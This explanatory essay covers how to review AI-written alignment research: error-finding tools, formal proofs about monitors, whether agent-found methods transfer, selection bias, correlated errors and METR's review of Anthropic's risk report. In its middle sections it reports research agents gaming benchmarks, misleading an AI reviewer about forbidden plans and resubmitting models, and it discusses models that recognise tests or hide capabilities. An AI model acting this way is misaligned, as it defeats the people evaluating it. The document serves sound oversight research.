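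Many papers arrive without code or logs, so the reviewer has only the text. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from 83 papers containing 91 errors. The papers' own authors had acknowledged every error, and each had led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91, so a reviewer would have had to check about 16 reports to find one known error.

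Later scores are much higher. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 SPOT errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them when asked once. Google's tool found 89.7% with the same model. It divides the paper into parts, examines each at length and merges the findings.

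These figures are not comparable with the earlier 21.1%, because they leave out errors in images and the grader accepted differently worded descriptions. They also don't include false alarms. When Google offered the tool to authors at two conferences, 56% of survey respondents at one and 65% at the other rated its feedback as mostly or entirely factual. Even so, 35% of respondents at the machine-learning conference ICML reported that it had found a significant gap in their theory.

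*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports a test in which general-purpose models together caught 91 of 100 planted errors. Adding commercial reviewing tools raised the total to 93. Leading models cost about four cents per error caught, but the test did not measure false alarms, and paying a person to check those would cost far more.

How many errors an AI reports depends heavily on what the reviewer asks for. In *ProReviewer* (2026), AI systems that wrote ordinary reviews mentioned only about 15% to 27% of single planted errors. They had recorded some of the others in their working notes but left them out of the review. Asking for a list of errors, separately from any overall verdict, should reduce such omissions.

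A precise description of the task also reduces false alarms. When Dong's auditor checked scientific programs against a description of the whole research problem, it flagged 88% of the defective programs and 69% of the correct ones over eight readings. When the instructions named the step each program was meant to perform, the figures fell to 73% and 36%. This is a reason to state the central claim before asking a model to check the code.

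Tools help if they supply something the model lacks. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a system that had to look up citations was by far the best at finding citation errors in astrophysics papers. It had no clear advantage on machine learning papers, where the models' built-in knowledge of the literature seemed better.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

For a mathematical result, the proof takes the place of the decisive experiment. Jayaram and colleagues note that checking a dense proof by hand can take days, and an AI reviewer that finds no error may have missed one.

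A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of this doubt. The author, human or AI, writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the definitions and stated assumptions. If the check succeeds, the reviewer doesn't need to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it. Bowkis and colleagues give proving a theorem as one example of a crisp task.

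The reviewer still has to read the formal statement and its definitions. Suppose an agent proves that a monitor catches every harmful action:

for every action a in A, if harmful(a), then flagged(a).

The theorem can be useless even if its proof is correct. A monitor that flags every action satisfies it. If A contains only the actions in a test suite, the theorem doesn't cover anything else a model might do. If "harmful" means using a command on a forbidden list, a model could do damage with permitted commands and the theorem would still hold. And if the definitions accidentally make it impossible for any action to be harmful, the theorem is true of every monitor, and Lean will still accept the proof.

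Lean can't detect these faults because the alignment claim is in ordinary language and only the formal statement is in code. A reviewer has to compare the two, and can start by restating the formal statement in plain words before reading the agent's explanation of it. The reviewer can also check whether the definitions correctly classify a few concrete actions, including one clearly harmful and one clearly harmless. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, which exposes any step the agent assumed instead of proving.

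The theorem must also apply to the real system. If it assumes that the monitor sees every action before the model carries it out, someone has to test whether the installed software works that way.

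## Testing whether a result holds on new data, larger models and real systems

A method can be cleanly coded and honestly reported and still work only on the test its developer used. Researchers can check this by testing it in other settings. Anthropic did this in two experiments in 2026. AI agents invented alignment methods, and researchers then tried some of them on new data, larger models and Claude itself.

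### A weak teacher and a strong student

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes AI agents working on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only the judgements of a less capable one. People would face a similar problem in supervising AI more capable than they are. The less capable model, the teacher, had half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. In the main task, the student had to learn to pick the better of two chatbot answers by training on the teacher's choices, many of which were wrong.

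The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. EleutherAI points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0. A good method therefore has to make the student disagree with its teacher where the teacher is wrong.

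Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents never saw the test answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score each time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into validation data, so they tried two of the agents' methods on two new tasks, judging solutions to mathematics problems and computer programs. They let themselves retune the settings but not change the methods.

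According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the answers the student would have given before any training, and those were much worse for code than for mathematics.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method", but according to the technical report, the method tested had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. The trial is therefore no evidence about the method with a PGR of 0.97.

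The Sonnet 4 test isn't conclusive about the 0.78 method either. That method estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, partly from how strongly the student model prefers one answer to the other. Sonnet 4's measured preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they measured these preferences badly, since they only asked for a one-letter choice and never let the model reason first. When a method fails to transfer, a reviewer should find out which step failed before discarding the idea.

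### Shortcuts that survive an unfamiliar test

Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, the most common answer to a question was usually right, so one agent had the student choose it and ignore the teacher. In the coding task, agents ran the programs instead of judging them, or worked out which programs came from the same AI model and how reliable that model was. Agents also recovered a few hidden answers from changes in their scores, and kept the random seed that scored best.

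Anthropic detected these entries and disqualified them, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks. Limiting submissions prevented the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

The usual way to expose a shortcut is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data unlike the training data, but some shortcuts in this experiment passed it. The unfamiliar mathematics questions came from a different competition, and the unfamiliar coding questions were harder ones from the same collection. The patterns the agents exploited were still there, probably because the researchers had assembled the test data in the same way as the training data. For example, following the majority also works on hard questions, as long as the set contains many attempted solutions to each. It would not have been possible with only one solution per question.

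A test for shortcuts therefore needs data that someone else collected and labelled using a different procedure. The chat methods had some protection against shortcuts, because the agents developed them before anyone applied them to mathematics or code.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues' August study included more of these tests from the start. It covered ten failures, such as deception, jailbreaks, hallucination, privacy violations and social bias, in open models with two to seven billion parameters.

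The agents' score was a geometric mean, so neglecting one benchmark lowered it a lot. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden in a part of the system that the agents had no permission to read. This benchmark had to test the same behaviour in a different setting. For example, the hidden test for prompt injection had the model use software tools, which the visible tests did not. Other hidden tests were less demanding, such as the one for power seeking, which used new text-adventure games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising for.

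The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the visible benchmarks, according to Anthropic's summary of the August study. The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

For the remaining tests, Chen and colleagues picked the leading method with the best hidden score for each failure. They audited the models trained with these methods using Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test for several turns and tries to bring out the bad behaviour. A judge then rates the worst thing the model did from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because Chen and colleagues had not used the Petri scores to choose the methods. The methods also worked on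 models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

### What the capability check allowed

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so Chen and colleagues tested every method on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

The claim in Anthropic's summary that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities" is too generous. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The method for reward hacking also lost ten points in mathematics. These methods passed the capability check because each test had only 200 or 300 questions, too few to establish a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not certify that they are unchanged.

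Two further runs, on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, show how much the choice of checks matters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour together, as scored by Petri. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed this check, and the best method that passed scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed for the same reason.

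### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting an agent team from a human idea did not improve the team's results.

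The comparison favours the agents. The researchers described a method and never saw a score, while the agents could try about 150 methods and learn from each. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85%, an average of the best methods from several runs, with an average of 20% for six researchers' ideas. The geometric mean also penalised anyone with a single attempt, because neglecting one benchmark reduced the score to zero. Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that passed the capability check and scored above zero.

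The best human and AI methods against deception both trained the model to give the same answer with or without pressure, and the agents' version added refinements. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, but suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

### Cheating and the trial on a Claude model

An AI monitor read the log of every attempt, and a second review confirmed the 39 cases of cheating. Of these, 26 involved resubmitted models, ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the AI reviewer about a forbidden plan, with some attempts in more than one group. One resubmitted model reached the top three for its failure, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported method.

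The count of 39 is a minimum. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the agents still tend to reveal plans to cheat in their written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

Chen and colleagues' most realistic trial used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Over 60 hours, a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, while the full alignment training Anthropic gave the released model closed 72%.

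This trial was more encouraging than April's failed production trial, but it had no hidden test. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, and the 65% is the highest it obtained. The early version had already received some alignment training. The trial supports the claim that a small, cheap dataset can improve a near-production model on this audit. To show that the dataset could replace Anthropic's own training, someone would need to compare the two models on failures and tests that Sonnet 5 was not working on.

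### Which signals predicted transfer

Both experiments also tested whether anything visible early on could have predicted which methods would transfer.

**Several benchmarks or one.** The clearest evidence concerns the number of benchmarks. Chen and colleagues had one team optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but of two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). They then repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams, each using a different benchmark. All three improved their own scores, but the winners' average change on benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero. A large gain on one benchmark is very weak evidence that a method reduces the failure itself.

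Chen and colleagues tested whether a higher leaderboard score meant better behaviour. For each of two failures, they used Petri to audit four methods from different points on the leaderboard. Lower Petri scores are better.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
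| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmark score separated poor methods from average ones, but hardly separated average ones from the best. Reviewers at NeurIPS had the same trouble with papers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop being informative beyond a certain point, or that such small models can't become much safer. Noise in the scores would also produce this pattern. Eight audited methods are too few to tell which explanation is right, but the pattern is a good reason to test several methods from the upper half of a leaderboard instead of only the winner.

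**Novelty.** When Chen and colleagues forced more novelty, the audit results were mixed, and benchmark scores did not predict them. On sycophancy, the more novel method beat the ordinary one on the benchmarks but was barely better than the untrained model in the audit. On power seeking, the two methods had similar benchmark scores, but the more novel one did much better in the audit.

Neither the August study nor the April experiment measured whether simpler methods transferred better, though a method with many parts might seem more likely to be fitted to one test. In the August study, methods became more complex and scored higher as the search went on, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. In the April experiment, complexity levelled off while PGR kept rising.

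In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had one agent develop a machine-learning method, a second summarise it in a very short prompt, and a third try to reproduce the result from only the prompt and the training data. With a 32-token prompt (roughly 20 to 25 words), the third agent came close to or beat the original score in 38 of 41 cases. Bertran and colleagues then gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data. None of these 38 results could be reproduced from a 128-token prompt, and neither could six of the other 64.

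A reviewer could easily copy this test by giving a fresh agent a one-paragraph summary of a method and asking it to get the same result. But the test would probably miss April's shortcuts, because an instruction like "choose the most common answer" is short enough to fit in the summary.

A gain on held-out data was a better sign than the other signs, but how much it predicted depended on how much the held-out data differed from the rest. In April, one method scored well on held-out chat data but failed on code. In August, the methods that scored well on held-out data also did well in audits and on larger models. Chen and colleagues did not run those tests on methods with poor held-out scores, so nobody knows whether those methods would have failed.

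### The best of 150

Suppose 150 methods are all equally good and would each score 70% on an endless test. On a real test, each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. This is realistic for Chen and colleagues' benchmarks, which had about 200 questions on average:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points.

The highest of 150 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring method will therefore score about 78%, which is 8 points above its true performance, even though nobody has cheated or made a mistake.

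Testing on new questions removes this bias. The winner's luck on the first test doesn't affect its score on the new questions, so its expected score is 70% again. A single new score can still be several points too high or too low, and usually falls between 64% and 76%. Using 800 questions instead of 200 would halve that range.

The questions have to be new, because retraining the method with another random seed and reusing the old questions removes luck in the training but not luck in the choice of questions. The fresh test also works only once. If a reviewer retests five equally good finalists and reports the highest score, that score will be about 3.5 points too high.

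When methods really differ, less of the winner's lead is luck. Half of the lead is real if the true scores vary as much as the noise, as in the earlier citation example, and four-fifths is real if their standard deviation is twice that of the noise. A spread between methods is therefore reassuring if it is much larger than the noise.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in systems that repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep whichever version scores better. When the systems chose between versions using 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When one popular optimiser was given an already good starting point and 16 questions, its scores rose by 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

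To fix this, Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 questions that had not been used in the selection. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. They estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

Retesting can also reverse a ranking. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares reward functions found by an evolutionary search, which concentrates on whatever has scored well so far, with others found by random search. At first, the best evolutionary candidate scored 0.707 and the best random one 0.610. When the finalists were rerun with new random seeds, all three evolutionary ones scored lower and all three random ones scored higher, and the best random one led by 0.632 to 0.596. Finalists should all be given the same new test, but the paper notes that the two groups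 had different seeds, and that selection can't explain why the random finalists improved.

Agents can overfit to a set of models as well as a set of questions. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for ways to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, the agent's average error on six known models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

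AI companies select results in the same way when they can. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and publish only the best result.

Reusing a benchmark does not always do this much damage. In Bertran and colleagues' ordinary runs, agents tried up to several hundred models against the same validation data, which had at least 5,000 examples, and showed no sign of overfitting. With 5,000 questions, the best of 150 equally good methods would score less than 2 points above its true performance. A reviewer can estimate this gap for any leaderboard from the number of methods tried and the number of questions.

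### From small models to large ones

Testing every method on a large model would take too much compute, so researchers use small ones as a filter. Most evidence on how well this works comes from studies of training data. *DataDecide* (2025) reports that ranking datasets by their results on small models of a single size predicts well which will be best for a larger model. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several sizes were no more efficient. But a ranking at one size can't predict a crossover, where one dataset is better for small models and another for large ones.

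A small model also fails as a guide if it is too small. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that small models often respond to changes in training data as larger ones do, but that models about 370 times smaller than the target predicted its behaviour poorly. Chen and colleagues' largest increase in model size was a factor of 4.7. A target 370 times larger than a two-billion-parameter model would have 740 billion parameters.

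Small-model results may carry over to larger models less well for alignment methods than for training data, because some methods depend on abilities that only larger models have. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that ideas based on reinforcement learning, or on learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed on their small models, and they think such ideas might work on more capable ones. Testing on small models can therefore reject good methods as well as pass bad ones. Researchers have to run at least a few large experiments to find out whether a result holds at scale, because, as *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out, no number of small ones can settle it.

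### A ladder of tests

The tests below are ordered roughly by the resources they need, from least to most. Before each one, the reviewer should settle on the method and write down the passing score.

| Test | What a pass supports |
|---|---|
| 1. Retrain with new random seeds and score on new questions from the same benchmark | The gain is not just luck or selection |
| 2. Use a hidden benchmark for the same failure that other people built from different data | The gain does not depend on one test's format or on a flaw in its data |
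| 3. Test general abilities, refusals of harmless requests and other alignment failures | The method does no damage large enough for these tests to detect |
| 4. Run an open-ended audit over several turns | The gain holds in situations that nobody scripted in advance |
| 5. Try other families of model and several larger sizes | The method is not tied to one small model |
| 6. Apply the method to the intended model in the production training system, alongside the current method | The developer would gain by switching |
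| 7. Finish the model's training and repeat tests 2 to 4 | The gain survives in the model that people will use |
| 8. Release the model to a limited group and compare how often the failure occurs | The deployed system is safer in the uses it has met so far |

A researcher can reasonably spend a month extending a method once it has passed the first two tests. A developer who wants to cite the method as a reason to release a model needs it to pass the first seven. Neither of Anthropic's experiments included the seventh test.

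If a method fails a later test, the reviewer can still keep the narrower claim that the earlier tests support. The April method that failed on code may still be useful for judging mathematics, provided that anyone who adopts it knows about that failure.

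## Why many agreeing AI-written papers may be weak evidence

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually has many results to weigh. Ten favourable papers may be little more convincing than one if all ten could be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a set of sound papers can lead to a badly wrong safety assessment if the people combining them overlook such shared sources of error.

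In their example, an AI agent has written ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If a reviewer treats the papers as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But suppose all ten assume the persona selection model, a theory that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. If the theory is a poor guide to the next model's behaviour, all ten papers stop being good evidence at once. Auditing them one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each paper could be free of mistakes.

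Papers can be wrong in the same way because the agents that wrote them have the same weights, training data or reward model, because the same people reviewed them, or because they use the same methods and assumptions. Human researchers also share methods and assumptions, but AI agents may also come from the same training run.

### How many independent results there are

Suppose n papers each estimate the same quantity, such as how often a model deceives its users, and their errors are typically the same size. Averaging the papers cancels some of the error. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two papers, averaging all n is only as good as averaging

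n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent papers. This is the effective number of results.

| Average correlation r | Ten papers count as | A hundred papers count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.26 | 1.29 |

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so when r is 0.5, no quantity of papers is worth more than two independent ones.

Nobody has measured the error correlation r for AI-written alignment papers. The nearest evidence comes from models answering questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data barely changed the correlation. For human forecasters, the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, the three models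 provide as much evidence as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would provide as much as 1.9 to 2.5.

Models from different companies can make nearly identical mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they had no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong, so better models may not solve the problem.

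Voting doesn't remove shared errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the majority often outvoted models that had the correct answer. In the same way, a panel of AI reviewers could outvote the one member that had noticed a flaw.

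Some of this agreement may arise only because a question has one tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by using other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway. Someone choosing AI reviewers could avoid pairs whose wrong answers match more often than this estimate predicts.

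### What one shared assumption does to the odds

An average correlation poorly describes Bowkis and colleagues' example, in which one discovery could undermine every paper, so that case needs a different calculation.

Suppose a paper has a 0.8 probability of a favourable result if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is not. Each independent favourable paper then doubles the odds that the model is safe, so ten of them raise even odds to 1,024 to 1.

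Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten papers is false. For example, they may all assume that the model can't recognise a test. If the assumption is false, each paper has a 0.8 probability of a favourable result whether or not the model is safe. The probability of ten favourable results is then

- if the model is safe: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107
- if the model is unsafe: 0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0216

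Dividing one by the other gives odds of about 5 to 1 that the model is safe. The chance that it is unsafe is therefore about one in six, compared with about one in a thousand in the calculation that assumed independence.

More papers that rely on the same assumption add little. Three favourable papers give odds of 3.3 to 1, and a hundred would give only 5 to 1. Checking the assumption helps far more. If an experiment reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 2%, the original ten papers would give odds of about 48 to 1. Using papers that rely on different assumptions also helps. If five papers relied on one assumption and five on an unrelated one, and each assumption had a 20% chance of being false, the odds would be about 20 to 1.

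A reviewer may not know which assumptions the papers share. Bowkis and colleagues add that the pattern of shared errors can change suddenly. For example, many papers might reasonably leave out gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. If a model then learned to do it, all their conclusions could become wrong at the same time.

Comparing papers two at a time can also miss a connection. For example, three papers might each have an even chance of being wrong, with the third wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of them are independent, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if all three were independent.

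### Agents that drift towards the same ideas

Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured how much the ideas of nine parallel agents converged in their experiment on weak-to-strong supervision. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training (where a model learns from its own outputs). At each stage they calculated the entropy of the mix, which is 0 bits if all nine agents work in one family and about 3.2 bits if each works in a different one.

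When the agents chose their own directions, they quickly concentrated on a few families of ideas, including self-training. The ideas stayed varied when the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely described direction, and that team also improved faster and reached a higher final score. Each condition had only one team of nine agents, so some of the difference may be luck.

The agents could read one another's findings, but their convergence on self-training also seems to come partly from the model itself. In earlier development work, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and those ideas clustered around self-training too. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the clustering but didn't eliminate it. The narrow range of sycophancy methods in Chen and colleagues' study also suggests that the model is part of the cause.

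Assigning agents different directions makes them search more widely, but it doesn't make their results independent. All nine agents ran on the same model and used the same data and scoring program, so a flaw in the data could have misled every one of them. A funder should credit such a team with exploring nine directions, but shouldn't treat agreement among its results as nine independent confirmations.

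### Ways to reduce or map the overlap

Varying the method will probably reduce shared errors more than using agents from several developers. Using several developers is the simplest option, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that it will help less than expected. If ten papers test a model's honesty by asking it questions, a study of its internal activity is likely to add more than an eleventh set of questions, because it can fail for different reasons. Researchers could measure how much using several developers helps by giving each developer's agents the same experiments with known flaws and counting how often the agents reach the same wrong conclusion.

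Another response is to map what the papers share. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which engineers have proposed for safety cases. In these diagrams, each claim is a node with a probability, and arrows run from it to the claims that depend on it. A shared assumption appears once, with arrows to every paper that relies on it, so nobody counts its support more than once. The 5-to-1 calculation above is a very small network of this kind.

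Someone still has to think of each assumption and give it a probability. The work also grows quickly, since ten papers form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. A reviewer with little time could record the model, data, test and main assumption each paper used, then test the assumption that would undermine the most papers if it were false.

A reviewer could instead ask an agent to select a few key papers, which leaves fewer connections to examine. But the reviewer then has to decide whether to trust the agent's selection, rather than how to combine the evidence.

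Bowkis and colleagues therefore suggest condensing the whole body of work, a process they call "compactification". An agent would periodically produce a few new pieces of research meant to capture the original papers' findings. A separate agent would read only these pieces and try to predict the original papers' conclusions. The condensed version would score higher the more accurate those predictions were, and developers could train agents to raise that score.

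Condensing hundreds of papers into a handful would make them easier to keep up with. But the score measures only how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from the condensed papers, even when those conclusions are wrong. If ten papers reach false conclusions because they share a false assumption, a perfect condensation will let the agent predict all ten. Condensing would help a reviewer find the assumption only if the new papers stated it openly, so the score should probably also reward stating assumptions openly.

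None of these responses has been tested on alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would help, such as asking agents to predict sets of events whose outcomes are correlated. In another experiment, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI assistance. They also warn that existing methods for breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, including debate between AIs, lack a way to recombine the answers when their uncertainties overlap.

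### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers already have to combine evidence in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. One step in the argument is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour broadly and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic bases this claim on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests of them.

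Anthropic judges that each line of evidence makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Concluding from these judgments that it is "very unlikely" makes sense only if the lines could fail separately. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That could weaken both the results on current models and the reassuring experience with earlier ones.

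METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In terms of the earlier calculation, they doubted that an unsafe model would have produced noticeably worse results.

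Relying on limited capabilities is sensible because the argument can hold even if the alignment tests are misleading. But it isn't completely independent of those tests, since a model that recognised them might also hide what it can do. Anthropic lists stronger hidden capabilities as another limitation. The argument also gets weaker as models become more capable.

The reviewers read an internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Omissions can also greatly change the odds in the earlier example with independent papers. There, an unfavourable result has a probability of 0.2 if the model is safe and 0.6 if it is not, so it divides the odds that the model is safe by three. If a developer published the ten favourable papers and withheld four unfavourable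 ones, readers would calculate odds of 1,024 to 1, but with all fourteen papers they would calculate only about 13 to 1.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, though it made no redactions.

METR had much more private data for two November assessments of AI's role in speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help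 other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra objects to relying on private judgements of this kind in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that the field can't develop safety standards from opaque judgement. The October review supports part of this argument, since the public evidence made the monitoring look better than it was. But the review also shows the value of private access, which METR needed to correct that impression. When a developer won't publish the evidence, an outside reviewer can at least say how much of the conclusion depends on it. METR did this in November with a table of the important evidence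 it could and could not discuss.

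## Dividing review time and keeping score of the reviewers

METR's reviewers could concentrate on one section of one company's report. Someone with a thousand AI-written results can't examine each so closely, and has to choose which ones experts will review. A staged process makes this manageable by using quick checks to discard most of the results, so that people can spend longer on the rest.

### Four stages

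| Stage | Work | What to record | When to drop an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap screen | Software and AI models check that the code runs, the cited papers exist and the numbers match the log | The screen's version, score and reason | The central claim has a fault that a person can confirm in minutes |
| Expert reading | Specialists score the work before seeing anyone else's opinion | Scores, confidence, time spent and the probability that the result will replicate | The specialists are confident that it would not matter even if true |
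| Audit | A reviewer compares the central claim with the code and log | What the reviewer checked, could not check and found | The claim misdescribes what the agent did |
| Replication | An independent team repeats the decisive experiment on new questions | The result, next to everyone's forecasts | The effect is smaller than a threshold the team chose beforehand |

The record should include rejected outputs, so that if one version of the screen turns out to have misread a common file format, the team can find everything that version discarded.

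The organisers of the Alignment journal, a planned journal for alignment research, have designed a cautious first stage in which an AI model would point editors to faults that they can confirm from a quoted paragraph or two. If the model proves accurate, the system would return flawed papers automatically, and authors could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any real problem. Human authors have some reason to take this confirmation seriously, because ignoring a fair criticism wastes their time and harms their reputation. An AI agent could confirm anything instantly, so each resubmission from an agent should count towards a quota.

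At the reading stage, several opinions are better than one. Wang cites an analysis of 280 grant applications in which the average review score predicted the funding board's decision much better than a single reviewer's score did, though adding reviewers beyond the fourth brought little improvement.

### The arithmetic of two screens

Suppose agents produce 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are worth building on. A screen passes 80% of the good outputs and 20% of the rest. A second screen is equally accurate and makes errors independent of the first's. The table shows what remains after both screens, for this case and for one where the agents produce 10,000 outputs with the same 50 good ones.

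| | 1,000 outputs | 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 50 good (5%) | 50 good (0.5%) |
| After the first screen | 40 good among 230 (17%) | 40 good among 2,030 (2%) |
| After the second screen | 32 good among 70 (46%) | 32 good among 430 (7%) |

The AI conference AAAI had an AI model review all 22,977 papers in the main track of its 2026 meeting for less than $1 each. The Alignment journal's organisers estimate that a specialised AI report costs $30 to $50 and expect to pay human reviewers $500 to $2,000. If the first screen costs $1 per output, the second $40 and an expert reading $600, the small batch costs about $52,000, or $1,600 per good output. The large batch costs about $349,000, or $10,900 per good output.

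At any stage, a funder deciding whether to continue should count only the costs still to come. Reading the 70 outputs left from the small batch costs about $1,300 for each good one found, and reading the 430 left from the large batch costs about $8,100. A funder who values a good output at $5,000 should read the 70. For the 430, the funder should either find another inexpensive screen or stop.

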